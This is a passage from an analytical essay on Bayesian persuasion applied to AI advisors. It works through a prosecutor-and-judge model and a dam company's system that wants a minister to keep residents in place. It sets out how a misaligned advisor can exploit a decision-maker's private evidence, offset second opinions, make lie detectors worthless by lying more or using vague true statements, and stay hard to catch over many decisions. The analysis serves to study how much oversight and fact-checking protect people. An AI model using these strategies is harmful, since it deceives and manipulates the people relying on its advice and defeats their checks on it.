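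They also work out the sender's best rule. If the distribution of receivers' preferences has a fairly ordinary shape, such as a bell curve, the sender should reveal the truth when it is below some cutoff and lump together everything above it. The dam company's system would then describe a dam in poor condition accurately, but say only "safe enough" about all the others. If every type of receiver becomes harder to persuade, the cutoff rises and the receiver learns more. The system would therefore give more information to ministers the company knows are cautious.

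The engineer's report, however, is evidence about the dam, not about the minister's tastes. Guo and Shmaya (2019) study this kind of private information in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*. A sender wants a receiver to accept a project, and the receiver has her own evidence about its quality. Under the sender's best disclosure rule, each type of receiver accepts projects within some interval of quality, and the interval for a more optimistic type contains the interval for a less optimistic one. According to their 2017 conference abstract, the most pessimistic types reject projects they would benefit from accepting. The judge with the 75% signal makes the same kind of mistake when she acquits guilty defendants because her own evidence points to innocence.

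Bergemann and Morris show in their survey that, with one decision-maker, two possible truths and two actions, the advisor gains nothing by asking her what she knows. The judge would give whichever answer led to the more useful investigation, so any rule that gets honest answers from her achieves nothing that the prosecutor couldn't achieve without asking. Kolotilin and colleagues prove a similar result for their setting, and Guo and Shmaya find that the advisor's best rule in their model remains the best even if the advisor can tailor it to what the decision-maker reports.

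The result can fail once the decision-maker has a third option. In Bergemann and Morris's example, a firm can invest fully, invest a little or not invest at all, and a sender who asks the firm what it knows can achieve outcomes that a sender who doesn't ask cannot. A minister who could also evacuate only the lowest streets would be in the same position. If the system asked what her engineer had said, even a carefully chosen answer might help it influence her decision.

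### A person with nothing but a prior

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can gain from a misaligned AI system when she has no private signal. She faces n yes-or-no questions and gets one point for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers but wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. It commits to a rule for what to tell her, and she knows the rule. If several rules suit the AI equally well, Yachbes and Tardos assume it uses the one best for her.

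If the questions are independent, the AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treated each defendant when the judge had no signal, and the decision-maker's expected score is the same as if she had never consulted the AI.

She can gain something if the questions are related, because what the AI tells her about one may also reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score with the AI can be at most halfway between her score from the prior alone, R, and a perfect score:

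score with the AI ≤ (n + R)/2

Since the decision-maker can get at least half the questions right from the prior alone, her score with the AI is at most 3/2 times her score without it. The proof starts from the fact that when the true answer is "no", she can't both be right and give the AI the "yes" it wants. Every extra "yes" the AI can obtain therefore limits how many questions she can get right.

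The proof then shows that the AI can always obtain a good number of "yes" answers with a simple strategy. The AI draws a second, fictitious set of answers at random from the prior and shows the decision-maker both sets without saying which is true. On any question where at least one set has "yes", she thinks "yes" is at least 50% likely, so she answers "yes". The AI's best rule must do at least as well as this strategy, so it leaves her no more than the stated limit. The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos construct is below that limit. In their example with six related questions, her score is 39/31 times what it would be without the AI, or about 26% higher.

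The bound limits how much someone with only a prior can gain but doesn't ensure that she gains anything, so the word "guarantees" in the title could mislead. She can be sure only of her score from the prior. On a single question with a prior of 0.3, she stays at 70%, while the judge with a 60% signal reaches 80%. Even with related questions that each have that same prior, she can't average more than 85%, which is less than the judge achieves with a 69% signal.

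### What the judge's 80% depends on

The judge's gain depends heavily on the prosecutor's commitment. An earlier version of Kolotilin's paper shows that in the cheap-talk game, where the sender can't commit, the receiver learns nothing from him even when she has private information. The judge would be left with a 60% signal that can't change her verdict by itself, and her accuracy would fall back to 70%. The hidden signal helps her only because the prosecutor can commit to an informative investigation and needs a more informative one when she has the signal.

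The judge would do best under a different rule, where the prosecutor knows the truth, can prove it, and may withhold evidence but not falsify it. He would prove guilt whenever he could, so she would take his silence as proof of innocence and be right every time. Kolotilin notes that this version of the game always ends in full disclosure. The minister's position therefore depends partly on whether the dam company's system can misstate sensor readings or only omit them.

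The 80% figure also requires the judge to know the investigation's design. She convicts despite an exculpating signal only because she knows that the prosecutor recommends conviction for no more than 2/7 of innocent defendants. The prosecutor must also know that she has a signal. If he doesn't, he keeps his old design, and she is right in 76% of cases instead of 80%. Developers who trained an AI system without considering that ministers have engineers would be making the same mistake as this prosecutor.

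Finally, she must combine the two sources correctly, and the prosecutor must expect her to. If he knew that she would ignore her own evidence whenever he recommended conviction, he could go back to his old investigation, and she would be right in 70% of cases. Demanding too much evidence, however, can help her. If she had no private signal but was known to insist on an 80% probability of guilt, he would have to raise the public belief to 0.8 to get a conviction. He could do that in only 37.5 cases out of 100, including 30 with guilty defendants, and she would be right in 92.5. Demanding more evidence works only if the advisor can provide it and has a reason to do so. If the prosecutor could raise the public belief no higher than 0.6, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases.

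## What is left when the advisor can predict what the decision-maker knows?

The judge with a 60% signal was right in 80 cases out of 100 because the prosecutor could not see which way her signal pointed. An AI system that reads the engineer's report before it advises the minister can see the minister's information. Bergemann and Morris work out what an advisor can achieve in that position, using the example of a bank regulator and a depositor.

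### The regulator and the depositor

A depositor must decide whether to leave her money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If she withdraws, her payoff is 0. If she stays, she gains y when the bank is solvent and loses 1 when it is not. The gain y is less than 1, and Bergemann and Morris set it at 0.9 when they plot their results. With that value, she loses 0.05 on average by staying at even odds, so she withdraws. She stays only if the probability of solvency is at least 1/(1 + y), or 52.6%. The regulator wants her to stay whether or not the bank is solvent.

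If the depositor has no information of her own, the regulator reassures her about every solvent bank and 90% of insolvent ones. Out of 100 banks, 95 get the reassurance and 50 of those are solvent. That share is just high enough for her to keep her money in all 95, so on average she gains nothing.

She now gets a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the regulator can see it. Out of 100 banks, 50 produce a good signal, and 35 of these are solvent. She would leave her money in all 50 without any advice, so the regulator adds nothing. The other 50 produce a bad signal, and 15 of these are solvent. The regulator reassures her about the 15 solvent banks and 13.5 of the 35 insolvent ones, which again leaves her indifferent. Her average payoff is 0.165, all of it from the banks with a good signal.

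Bergemann and Morris give a formula for everything that such a regulator can bring about. Write ρB for the share of insolvent banks from which she withdraws, ρG for the share of solvent ones, and q for the accuracy of her signal. The regulator can achieve any combination that satisfies

ρB ≥ max{q(1 + y), 1} − y + yρG

The inequality above holds exactly when her average payoff, ½[y(1 − ρG) − (1 − ρB)], is at least as large as her unaided payoff, ½[max{q(1 + y), 1} − 1]. An omniscient regulator can therefore do anything that leaves her at least as well off as she would be alone, and the option it prefers leaves her exactly as well off.

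The table compares this regulator with one who knows how accurate her signal is but can't see the signal itself. The figures for the second regulator come from applying the judge's method to the bank.

| Accuracy of her signal | Withdrawals per 100 insolvent banks, signal seen | Her payoff alone, or with a regulator who sees the signal | Her payoff with a regulator who cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
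| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 10 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 57.5% | 19 | 0.046 | 0.117 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.165 | 0.257 |
| 82.5% | 67 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

At 52%, her signal is too weak by itself to make her stay. It has value only if the regulator can't see it.

The regulator achieves strictly less by asking a depositor what she has seen, which Bergemann and Morris call *private persuasion*, than it would if it were omniscient and already knew. When her signal is right 70% of the time, the omniscient regulator reassures depositors with a bad signal about only 39% of insolvent banks, so its advice to them is fairly informative. If the regulator had to ask, a depositor with a good signal would therefore claim to have a bad one, raising her payoff from 0.165 to 0.257. As with the judge, asking gains the regulator nothing over *public persuasion*, in which it can neither see the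 signal nor ask about it.

### Why better evidence still restrains an omniscient advisor

The depositor's case follows from a general theorem. In the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, one source is *more informative* than another if adding random errors to the first would reproduce the second. Bergemann and Morris report that, in every decision problem, giving the decision-maker a more informative source shrinks the set of outcomes an omniscient advisor can bring about. They also report that only a more informative source has this effect in every problem.

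A badly informed decision-maker doesn't limit the advisor any more than a well-informed one does, because the advisor can always tell her whatever a better source would have told her. But it can't make a well-informed decision-maker forget what she knows, so every recommendation has to persuade her despite that knowledge. So as her information improves, the set of outcomes the advisor can achieve either shrinks or stays the same. In the bank example, the set doesn't change until the signal's accuracy passes 52.6%.

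When the prosecutor can't see the judge's signal, improving that signal can leave her worse off, as it did at 70.7%. An omniscient prosecutor leaves her with the payoff she would get without advice, which never falls when her evidence improves.

### The judge again

The figures for the judge are again calculated here, not taken from a published paper. Her 60% signal points to guilt for 46 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 are guilty. A prosecutor who sees the signal recommends convicting those 18 and 18 innocent people. Among the 54 defendants whose signal points to innocence, he recommends convicting the 12 who are guilty and 12 who are not. In both groups, his recommendation to convict leaves her exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, and is right in 70 of the 100 cases, the same as if she had no signal.

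| Accuracy of the signal | Right per 100, signal alone | With a prosecutor who cannot see it | With a prosecutor who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 69% | 70 | 86.5 | 70 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The judge loses most from the prosecutor seeing her evidence when it is fairly good but not quite good enough to act on. Once it is good enough, she keeps its value even if he sees it, although he still gains. If her evidence is right 75% of the time, he gets 55 convictions in 100 cases when he sees it and about 44 when he doesn't, while she is right equally often either way.

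The stakes matter here too. The minister should evacuate whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If she initially puts it at 8%, a warning from an engineer who is right 60% of the time raises her estimate to 11.5%. That warning alone would be enough for her to evacuate, so it keeps its value even if the AI system has read it.

### How good does a guess have to be?

An advisor that hasn't seen the decision-maker's signal may still be able to guess it. Suppose the prosecutor guesses the judge's signal correctly with probability r, whatever the signal is, and his guess depends on the defendant's guilt only through that signal. At r = 50%, his guess is no better than chance.

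He recommends convicting every guilty defendant. He also recommends convicting an innocent defendant with probability x1 if he guesses that the judge's signal points to guilt, and x2 if he guesses that it points to innocence. The judge knows x1 and x2 but not what he guessed in the case before her.

When her signal points to guilt, she is looking at a group of 18 guilty and 28 innocent defendants. She follows "convict" only if at most 18 of the 28 innocent ones receive it, which means

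r·x1 + (1 − r)·x2 ≤ 9/14

When her signal points to innocence, the group contains 12 guilty and 42 innocent defendants, and the condition is

(1 − r)·x1 + r·x2 ≤ 2/7

The prosecutor wants as many false recommendations as these limits allow. If he guesses blindly, the two left-hand sides are equal and the tighter limit, 2/7, decides the matter. She is then right 80% of the time. When his guesses are better than that, he should make false recommendations only where he guesses that her signal points to guilt, because fewer of them then reach a judge with evidence of innocence. So x2 is zero and x1 is (2/7)/(1 − r). She convicts an innocent person in a share 0.28·r·x1 + 0.42·(1 − r)·x1 of all cases and makes no other mistakes, which gives

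accuracy = 1 − (0.12 − 0.04r)/(1 − r)

This holds until r reaches 9/13, or about 69%, where he hits the other limit too. From that point on, he gets 30 false convictions in every 100 cases, as many as if he could see her signal.

| Prosecutor's guess is right | Judge right per 100 | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 50 |
| 55% | 78.2 | 51.8 |
| 60% | 76 | 54 |
| 65% | 73.1 | 56.9 |
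| 69.2% or more | 70 | 60 |

At r = 60%, for example, he recommends convicting 24 innocent people. Her signal points to guilt for 12 of them and to innocence for the other 12. When her signal points to innocence, the defendants he recommends convicting include 12 guilty people and 12 innocent ones, so she is exactly 50% sure of guilt and convicts.

The prosecutor can therefore guess her evidence wrong almost a third of the time and still make it worthless to her. The weaker her evidence, the less accurate his guesses need to be. He must guess correctly 60% of the time if her signal is right 55% of the time, and 79% of the time if it is right 65% of the time.

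The advisor can also overrate his guesses about the judge's signal. Suppose he guesses correctly 60% of the time but acts as if he could see the signal, and the judge knows this. His recommendation to convict then fails to persuade her when her own evidence points to innocence. She convicts 32 people, when he could have secured 50 convictions by ignoring his guesses, and her verdict is right in 74 cases.

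Part of his advantage comes from her not knowing what he guessed. If she could see the guess along with the recommendation, he could no longer hide false recommendations among the sound ones he makes when he guesses the opposite. Her accuracy would stay at 80% until his guesses were right about 71% of the time, then drop to about 73% and decline gradually to 70% as his guesses became perfect. A minister who can inspect what the AI system has been told about her is in a somewhat similar position, provided the record is complete.

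### Learning how reliable a source is

The judge's 80% already allowed for a prosecutor who knew how reliable her signal was, but not what it showed about today's defendant. Vurankaya and Topcu designed a procedure for learning that reliability. After each round, the sender finds out both what the receiver did and what the truth was. The sender holds the public belief at one level for many rounds, records how often the receiver acts in each state of the world, then changes the level and repeats.

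Applying the method to the judge would show that she never convicts when the public belief is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, she convicts 60% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, and above 0.6 she convicts everyone. The jumps at 0.4 and 0.6 mark the range in which her evidence matters, and their heights show how accurate it is.

With many possible truths and signals, her behaviour can divide the space of beliefs into exponentially many regions, too many to explore one by one. Vurankaya and Topcu have the sender search along a single, randomly chosen line through that space. Along this line, the chance that she takes a given action changes in only one direction, so the sender can find each jump by repeatedly halving an interval. There is at most one jump for each signal she might receive. The sender then chooses a rule that keeps a safety margin around every estimated jump.

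Vurankaya and Topcu get their bound on the sender's total loss, T^(3/4) over T rounds, by balancing the loss during exploration against the loss afterward. Exploring for about T^(3/4) rounds gets the sender within about T^(−1/4) per round of the best rule, and over the remaining rounds that shortfall also adds up to about T^(3/4). These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether a faster method exists.

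The judge keeps her 80% against such a sender. Her verdict may reveal her signal, but by then she has decided. A conversation is less safe in this respect. If the minister answers the system's first argument by asking about seepage, she has probably revealed what her engineer wrote while the system still has time to produce another argument.

### A second opinion that anyone can look up

A minister who distrusts the company's system might ask the AI assistant on her phone. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that an advisor can often anticipate the assistant's answer, or even reproduce it by putting the question to the same tool. The advisor then knows what the assistant will tell her, even though it doesn't control how she gets the answer.

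In the model, the decision-maker estimates a number by taking a weighted average of her own initial guess, the advisor's figure and, if she consults it, the assistant's figure. Suppose she is estimating how many hours remain before the water reaches a dangerous level, and she weights each source equally. Her guess and the assistant's figure are both 20, but the company wants her to believe 30. If the advisor is sure she will consult the assistant, it says 50, because the average of 20, 20 and 50 is 30. If it were sure she wouldn't, it would say 40, and her estimate would still be 30.

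The advisor does less well if it doesn't know whether she will consult the assistant. If the chance is one half, the best figure it can give her is about 43 hours. She then ends up at 31.5 hours if she doesn't consult the assistant and 27.7 if she does, so the advisor misses its target slightly either way. It loses nothing if she is certain to consult the assistant or certain not to. Always getting a second opinion from the same popular tool therefore gives no protection in this model.

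When the advisor can predict only part of the assistant's answer, it offsets that part and has to accept the rest. This makes her final estimate less certain but no more accurate on average. If she always consults the assistant and the unpredictable part of its answer typically varies by 6 hours, her estimate varies by about 2 hours around the company's 30.

The model is pessimistic because the decision-maker takes every figure at face value. She never asks why the company's system gives 50 when everyone else says 20, though the judge or the depositor certainly would. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who gave their initial judgment roughly a third of the weight when they saw two AI recommendations. The recommendations were fixed in advance rather than generated by live systems. The participants' forecasts were more accurate on average when the advice offset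 the second source's error than when it was unadjusted, so an advisor who wants the right answer can use the same technique.

### How well can models predict a particular person?

The 69% threshold matters little unless AI systems can reach it. The most ambitious attempt to predict human choices in general is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model trained on psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that Centaur was trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that it outperformed every specialised model of those tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) adds that it did so for participants left out of the training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the weaker claim that it predicts the decisions of some participants. Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling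 thought. That is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but an advisor needs only accurate predictions.

Predicting what people typically do in an experiment is easier than predicting how one person differs from the rest. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder kind of prediction on people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to create a "digital twin", then asked both the person and the twin 164 new questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographic details scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

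For each question, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' answers averaged about 0.20. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would mean guessing right 60% of the time. A prosecutor who guessed this well would bring the judge down from 80% to 76%.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the scores make the predictions look better than they are, because most of the accuracy comes from knowing the average answer to each question. About 61% of the variation in people's deviations from that average is stable, meaning it reappears when the same people answer again some weeks later. Most of this stable variation is specific to the question. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini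 3 Pro, did no better in the comparison than GPT-4.1.

The model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but about 1% on 29 questions about other matters. A politician's policy views are presumably even easier to predict, since she has stated many of them in public.

The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys. The researchers then asked the model to answer other questions as each person would.

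| How the prediction was made | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both the interview and survey answers, the model closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of the person's own answers. With 80% of each interview removed, it still scored 67.1%.

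These percentages are not values of r, because many questions had more than two possible answers and some answers were much more common than others. For yes-or-no questions, Park and colleagues estimate an underlying correlation of 0.76 between the simulations and the people. If that figure held for a single, evenly split question, the model's guess would be right about 77% of the time, well above the judge's threshold.

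The gap between these results and those of Peng and colleagues probably reflects differences in the information more than in the model. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The advantage disappeared where people had said less that was relevant. In games played for real money, the simulations were no closer to people's choices than the average choice was. Writing samples also seem to help less than interviews. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that personality predictions based on a person's text mostly stay close to the population average, though GPT-4 is a partial exception.

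All of these studies predict attitudes, traits or choices, but the minister's private signal is the engineer's report to her. A system could predict her opinion on every policy question and still not know whether the engineer found seepage that morning. To guess that, it needs its own source, such as her mail, her calendar or the way she phrases her questions. The strongest evidence for predictability is about what she already thinks, which is much easier to guess than a recent report from someone the system has never heard of.

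### Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

If prediction gives an advisor as much power as the theory suggests, AI systems should be more persuasive when they have information about the people they are talking to. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. As *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises it, GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without such information. That comparison both replaces the human with an AI and adds personal information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information.

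*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults that measured the effect of personalisation separately from the effect of telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence. In one version of personalisation, the AI received the participant's initial opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and her written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models on such data together with nine demographic and political details. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and never by more than 1 extra point. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more than a basic instruction did.

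This is strong evidence that current systems gain little from a profile when they argue about politics, but weaker evidence about the minister. The comparison group also talked with the AI, and conversations lasted seven turns on average, so those participants had plenty of opportunity to reveal their views. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of knowing someone's opinions in advance rather than learning them during the conversation. Participants also had opinions and reasons, but the experimenters gave them no private evidence on a question with a right answer, and that is the kind of evidence the prosecutor exploits.

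Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that some studies find an advantage for tailored messages, while other large studies find little benefit over a good generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared AI-written appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals matched to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for a different sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. The prosecutor who overrated his guesses was hurt in the same way, by tailoring his case to guesses that were wrong.

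## Do occasional fact-checks restrain the advisor?

When the AI system can read the engineer's report, or guess it well enough, the minister may get no more than her unaided payoff. She can still try to check whether the system's statements are true. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, add such a check to the persuasion model. Whenever the advisor makes a false statement, there is a fixed chance, the *lie detection probability*, that the decision-maker learns it is false. True statements never set off the detector. Both sides know this probability, and the advisor still commits to a rule in advance. Min and Ederer find that a detector can catch half of all lies and still leave the decision-maker no better off.

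### Lying more to make up for it

Suppose the judge has no signal of her own but has a detector that catches half of all lies. The prosecutor now calls each defendant guilty or innocent. If he kept his old rule, he would call all 30 guilty defendants guilty, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The detector would expose 15 of these 30 lies, and the judge would be right in 85 cases out of 100. When she heard "guilty" and no alarm, she would be 67% sure of guilt, which is more than she needs to convict.

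The prosecutor can exploit that extra confidence by lying more. He calls 60 innocent defendants guilty, the detector exposes 30 of these lies, and the other 30 get through. When the judge hears no alarm, she is again 50% sure that the defendant is guilty. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, and is right in 70 cases, the same as if she had no detector.

This works until he has no innocent defendants left to lie about. If he calls all 70 guilty and the detector catches a share q of lies, 70(1 − q) of them get through. He needs 30 to get through, so he can make up for the detector completely as long as q is at most 4/7, or about 57%. In general, let µ be the prior probability of the state the advisor wants to claim, and t the belief at which the decision-maker does what it wants. The detector is worthless to her up to a lie detection probability of

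1 − µ(1 − t)/(t(1 − µ))

In Min and Ederer's example, µ is 1/3 and t is 1/2, so the threshold is also 1/2. The threshold is higher for a decision-maker who is harder to convince. If the judge insisted on being 80% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get only 7.5 lies past her without the detector. He would then have so many other innocent defendants to lie about that the detector would have to catch 89% of lies before it helped her.

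The table applies their formulas to the original judge.

| Share of lies caught | Innocent defendants called guilty (of 70) | Guilty defendants called innocent (of 30) | Convictions per 100 | Judge right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 57% | 70 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 13.3 | 50 | 80 |
| 90% | 67.7 | 23.2 | 39.1 | 90.9 |

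Above the threshold, the prosecutor starts calling some guilty defendants innocent, and the judge still convicts them. The detector will probably expose such a lie, and she then knows that the defendant is guilty. When it misses one, she hears "innocent" and no alarm, but enough of the defendants in that group are now guilty that she convicts them all. She acquits only when the detector exposes a false accusation. Better detection now helps her, but the detector must catch three lies in four for her to reach the 80% she got from a hidden signal that was right only 60% of the time.

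### Why the weaker source does more

The detector responds to what the prosecutor says, which he chooses. If it misses a lie, the judge has no other evidence against that lie, so the prosecutor only has to control how many lies get past. The hidden signal responded to the defendant's guilt instead, so the prosecutor could not make up for it by lying more and had to cut his false recommendations from 30 to 20.

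Min and Ederer make a related comparison with *state detection*, in which the decision-maker sometimes learns the truth regardless of what the advisor said. The prosecutor's message matters only when she doesn't learn the truth, so he keeps his old rule, and she gains whenever she does learn it. If she learns the truth in 50 of 100 cases, she is right in all 50 of those and in 35 of the rest, for a total of 85. Any chance of learning the truth, however small, raises her accuracy. A 10% chance raises it to 73%.

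A detector that only confirms true statements has the same effect on payoffs as one that only exposes lies, so it is also worthless at low detection rates. But if the two detectors always work on the same cases, together they amount to state detection.

What the minister learns from a check depends on the kind of check she uses. Min and Ederer acknowledge that their model is closer to flagging misinformation than to traditional fact-checking, which rates a checked claim true or false and leaves the rest visibly unchecked. If the minister phones the control room, she learns the water level whether or not the system lied about it. If she relies on software that warns her about false statements, the absence of a warning could mean that a statement is true or that the software missed a lie.

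The real-world evidence for the model is thin. Min and Ederer point out that Donald Trump made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims during his first term, and that he lied more often as fact-checking increased. They also cite a study in which fact-checks had minimal effects on how voters judged candidates. Both observations fit the model, but voters might believe a correction and not care, and no politician commits to a known rule for lying.

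### Misleading without a detectable lie

The judge's case has only two possible truths. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more, lie detection has no effect on either side's payoff, however strong it is. One of the strategies in their proof works like a code. If the dam could be sound, worn or failing, the system might say "failing" to get people to stay and "sound" to get them to leave, using each word only when it was false. The lie detector's alarm would then be equally likely in every case and give the minister no information, but she would still follow the advice because she knew the code. A real system is unlikely to advise anyone this way, since a listener who took it literally would do the opposite of what was intended.

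Vague statements are a more realistic way to get past the detector. If the prosecutor is allowed to say "guilty or innocent", which is always true, he can say it about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and correctly call the other 40 innocent. He still gets his 60 convictions, and even a perfect detector never flags him because he never lies. Similarly, an AI system could tell the minister that the readings are "consistent with a sound dam", which may be true even when the dam is about to fail.

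False alarms don't help the judge either. If the detector catches half of all lies but also flags 5% of true statements, the prosecutor adjusts again and gets 57 convictions instead of 60. The judge convicts slightly fewer innocent people, but the false alarms also lead her to acquit one or two guilty ones, so she is still right in 70 cases.

A decision-maker with more than two options may be in a better position. If the minister would evacuate only the lowest streets without advice, even a weak detector can reduce the advisor's payoff, but this doesn't establish that the minister gains.

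### An advisor only partly bound by its rule

An AI system may follow a known pattern most of the time but not always. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study an advisor that has to follow its rule only with some probability. Otherwise, it learns the truth and says whatever suits it. The decision-maker can't tell whether the rule was binding.

In one example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. If the bank always follows the announced method, she chooses a method that leaves the firm with an expected profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If she can dictate the result a third of the time, the firm no longer trusts that report enough to make a large investment. She then has to commission a report that would reveal the truth whenever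 she doesn't interfere, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Weaker commitment by the advisor, here the leader, can therefore help the decision-maker, here the firm, because the advisor has to offer more information to be believed.

Min and Ederer add lie detection to this setting and find that better detection can hurt. In one example, a prosecutor's reporting rule binds him a third of the time. With no detector, the judge would acquit on hearing "guilty" even if the prosecutor's rule were completely honest, because he could accuse everyone whenever it didn't bind. She would convict only if a detector exposed a lie that a defendant was innocent, so he calls guilty people innocent, hoping to be exposed. As the detection rate rises from zero to 36%, the judge convicts more guilty people this way, and her accuracy rises from 70% to about 81%.

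When the detector catches about 36% of lies, it removes enough false accusations to make the rest believable. The prosecutor goes back to accusing innocent people, and her accuracy drops to 70%, where it stays until the detector catches 57% of lies. These numbers are a poor guide to practice because they assume that the advisor lies in order to be exposed and that the two sides settle on the outcome that suits him best. It is more plausible that a moderately good detector can make the statements it doesn't flag more persuasive, which is what causes the drop here.

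### When exposure is worse than honesty

The prosecutor loses nothing if the detector catches him in a false accusation, because the judge then acquits, as she would have done if he had told the truth. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies an advisor who does have something to lose. That advisor cannot commit in advance to how he will report, but his aims partly overlap with the decision-maker's.

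In this model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, which could be the share of households that can safely stay in the valley. The advisor wants a number slightly higher than the right one, by an amount b, and its loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what the decision-maker does. If it tells the truth, its loss is b². If she catches it in a false claim, she goes to whichever end of the scale is further from the claim. A lie is therefore a gamble between two outcomes at least half the scale apart. If she catches lies with probability p, even the advisor best placed to lie expects a loss of at least p(1 − p)/4, which is the variance of that gamble. It does better by telling the truth if

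p(1 − p)/4 ≥ b²

If the advisor wants 10 percentage points more than is right, catching about 4% of lies is enough to support complete honesty. If it wants 20 points more, the required detection rate is 20%, and beyond 25 points, no rate below 100% is enough.

When the advisor must make precise claims, very good detection can undermine complete honesty. With a 10-point bias, complete honesty fails again once the detection rate exceeds about 98%, because the advisor can then tell a lie it expects the decision-maker to catch in order to get the extreme action she takes in response. Allowing vague claims removes this upper limit, although vagueness made the detector ineffective in Min and Ederer's model.

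The result is encouraging, but it depends on how the decision-maker reacts to a lie. For it to hold, a minister who learned that the advisor had falsely claimed 40% of households could stay would have to let everyone stay. The theory allows this reaction because no advisor should tell that lie in the first place, so she may believe anything about one who does. A real minister would be unlikely to react this way. Complete honesty is also only one of several possible outcomes in the model. Finally, the dam company wants everyone to stay whatever the truth, which makes it far more biased than Balbuzanov's advisor.

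*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Tam and Sadakane, 2022) also assumes that the advisor can't commit to a rule in advance, but in its model each check lowers the decision-maker's payoff. In the outcome that is best for her, advisors in the most favourable situations make precise, true claims. Advisors in the least favourable situations make the same claims falsely, and she inspects these claims at random. Advisors in between make a vague claim that she never inspects. Tam and Sadakane find that lie detection helps her more than state verification, because it gives advisors in moderate and favourable situations a reason to be truthful. The ranking was the opposite for the judge, whose prosecutor had committed to a rule and shared no interests with her.

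### How many decisions it takes to expose a liar

If the same system advises the minister many times, she can compare its record with her own evidence. Assume that an honest system is always right, that her private signal is right 60% of the time, and that the system can't see it. Her signal then disagrees with an honest system in 40% of cases and with one that always lies in 60%.

Over n decisions, the expected numbers of disagreements differ by 0.2n. Chance moves each number by a typical amount of about √(0.24n), its standard deviation. Suppose she draws a line halfway between the two and wants at most a 5% chance of error on each side. Each expected number must then be 1.645 standard deviations from the line, so

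0.2n = 2 × 1.645 × √(0.24n)

which gives n of about 65.

A system that lies in only 5% of cases is much harder to detect. Her signal disagrees with it 41% of the time, compared with 40% for an honest system, so the gap is 1 percentage point instead of 20. The number of decisions she needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it rises from 65 to about 26,000, or 71 years at one decision a day. If her signal were right 90% of the time, she would need about 700.

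Checks that settle whether a claim was true are likely to expose a lying system after far fewer decisions than the comparison with the decision-maker's own signal requires. If a system lies in 5% of cases, it tells about fifty lies in 1,000 claims. If she checks a random 5% of those claims, or about fifty, each lie has a 95% chance of escaping. The chance that all fifty lies escape is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%, so she has about a 92% chance of catching at least one.

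One false claim doesn't prove the system lied, though. An honest system that is right 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 claims, and the same checks would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. She needs to look at whether the errors favour the dam company.

### How large a penalty has to be

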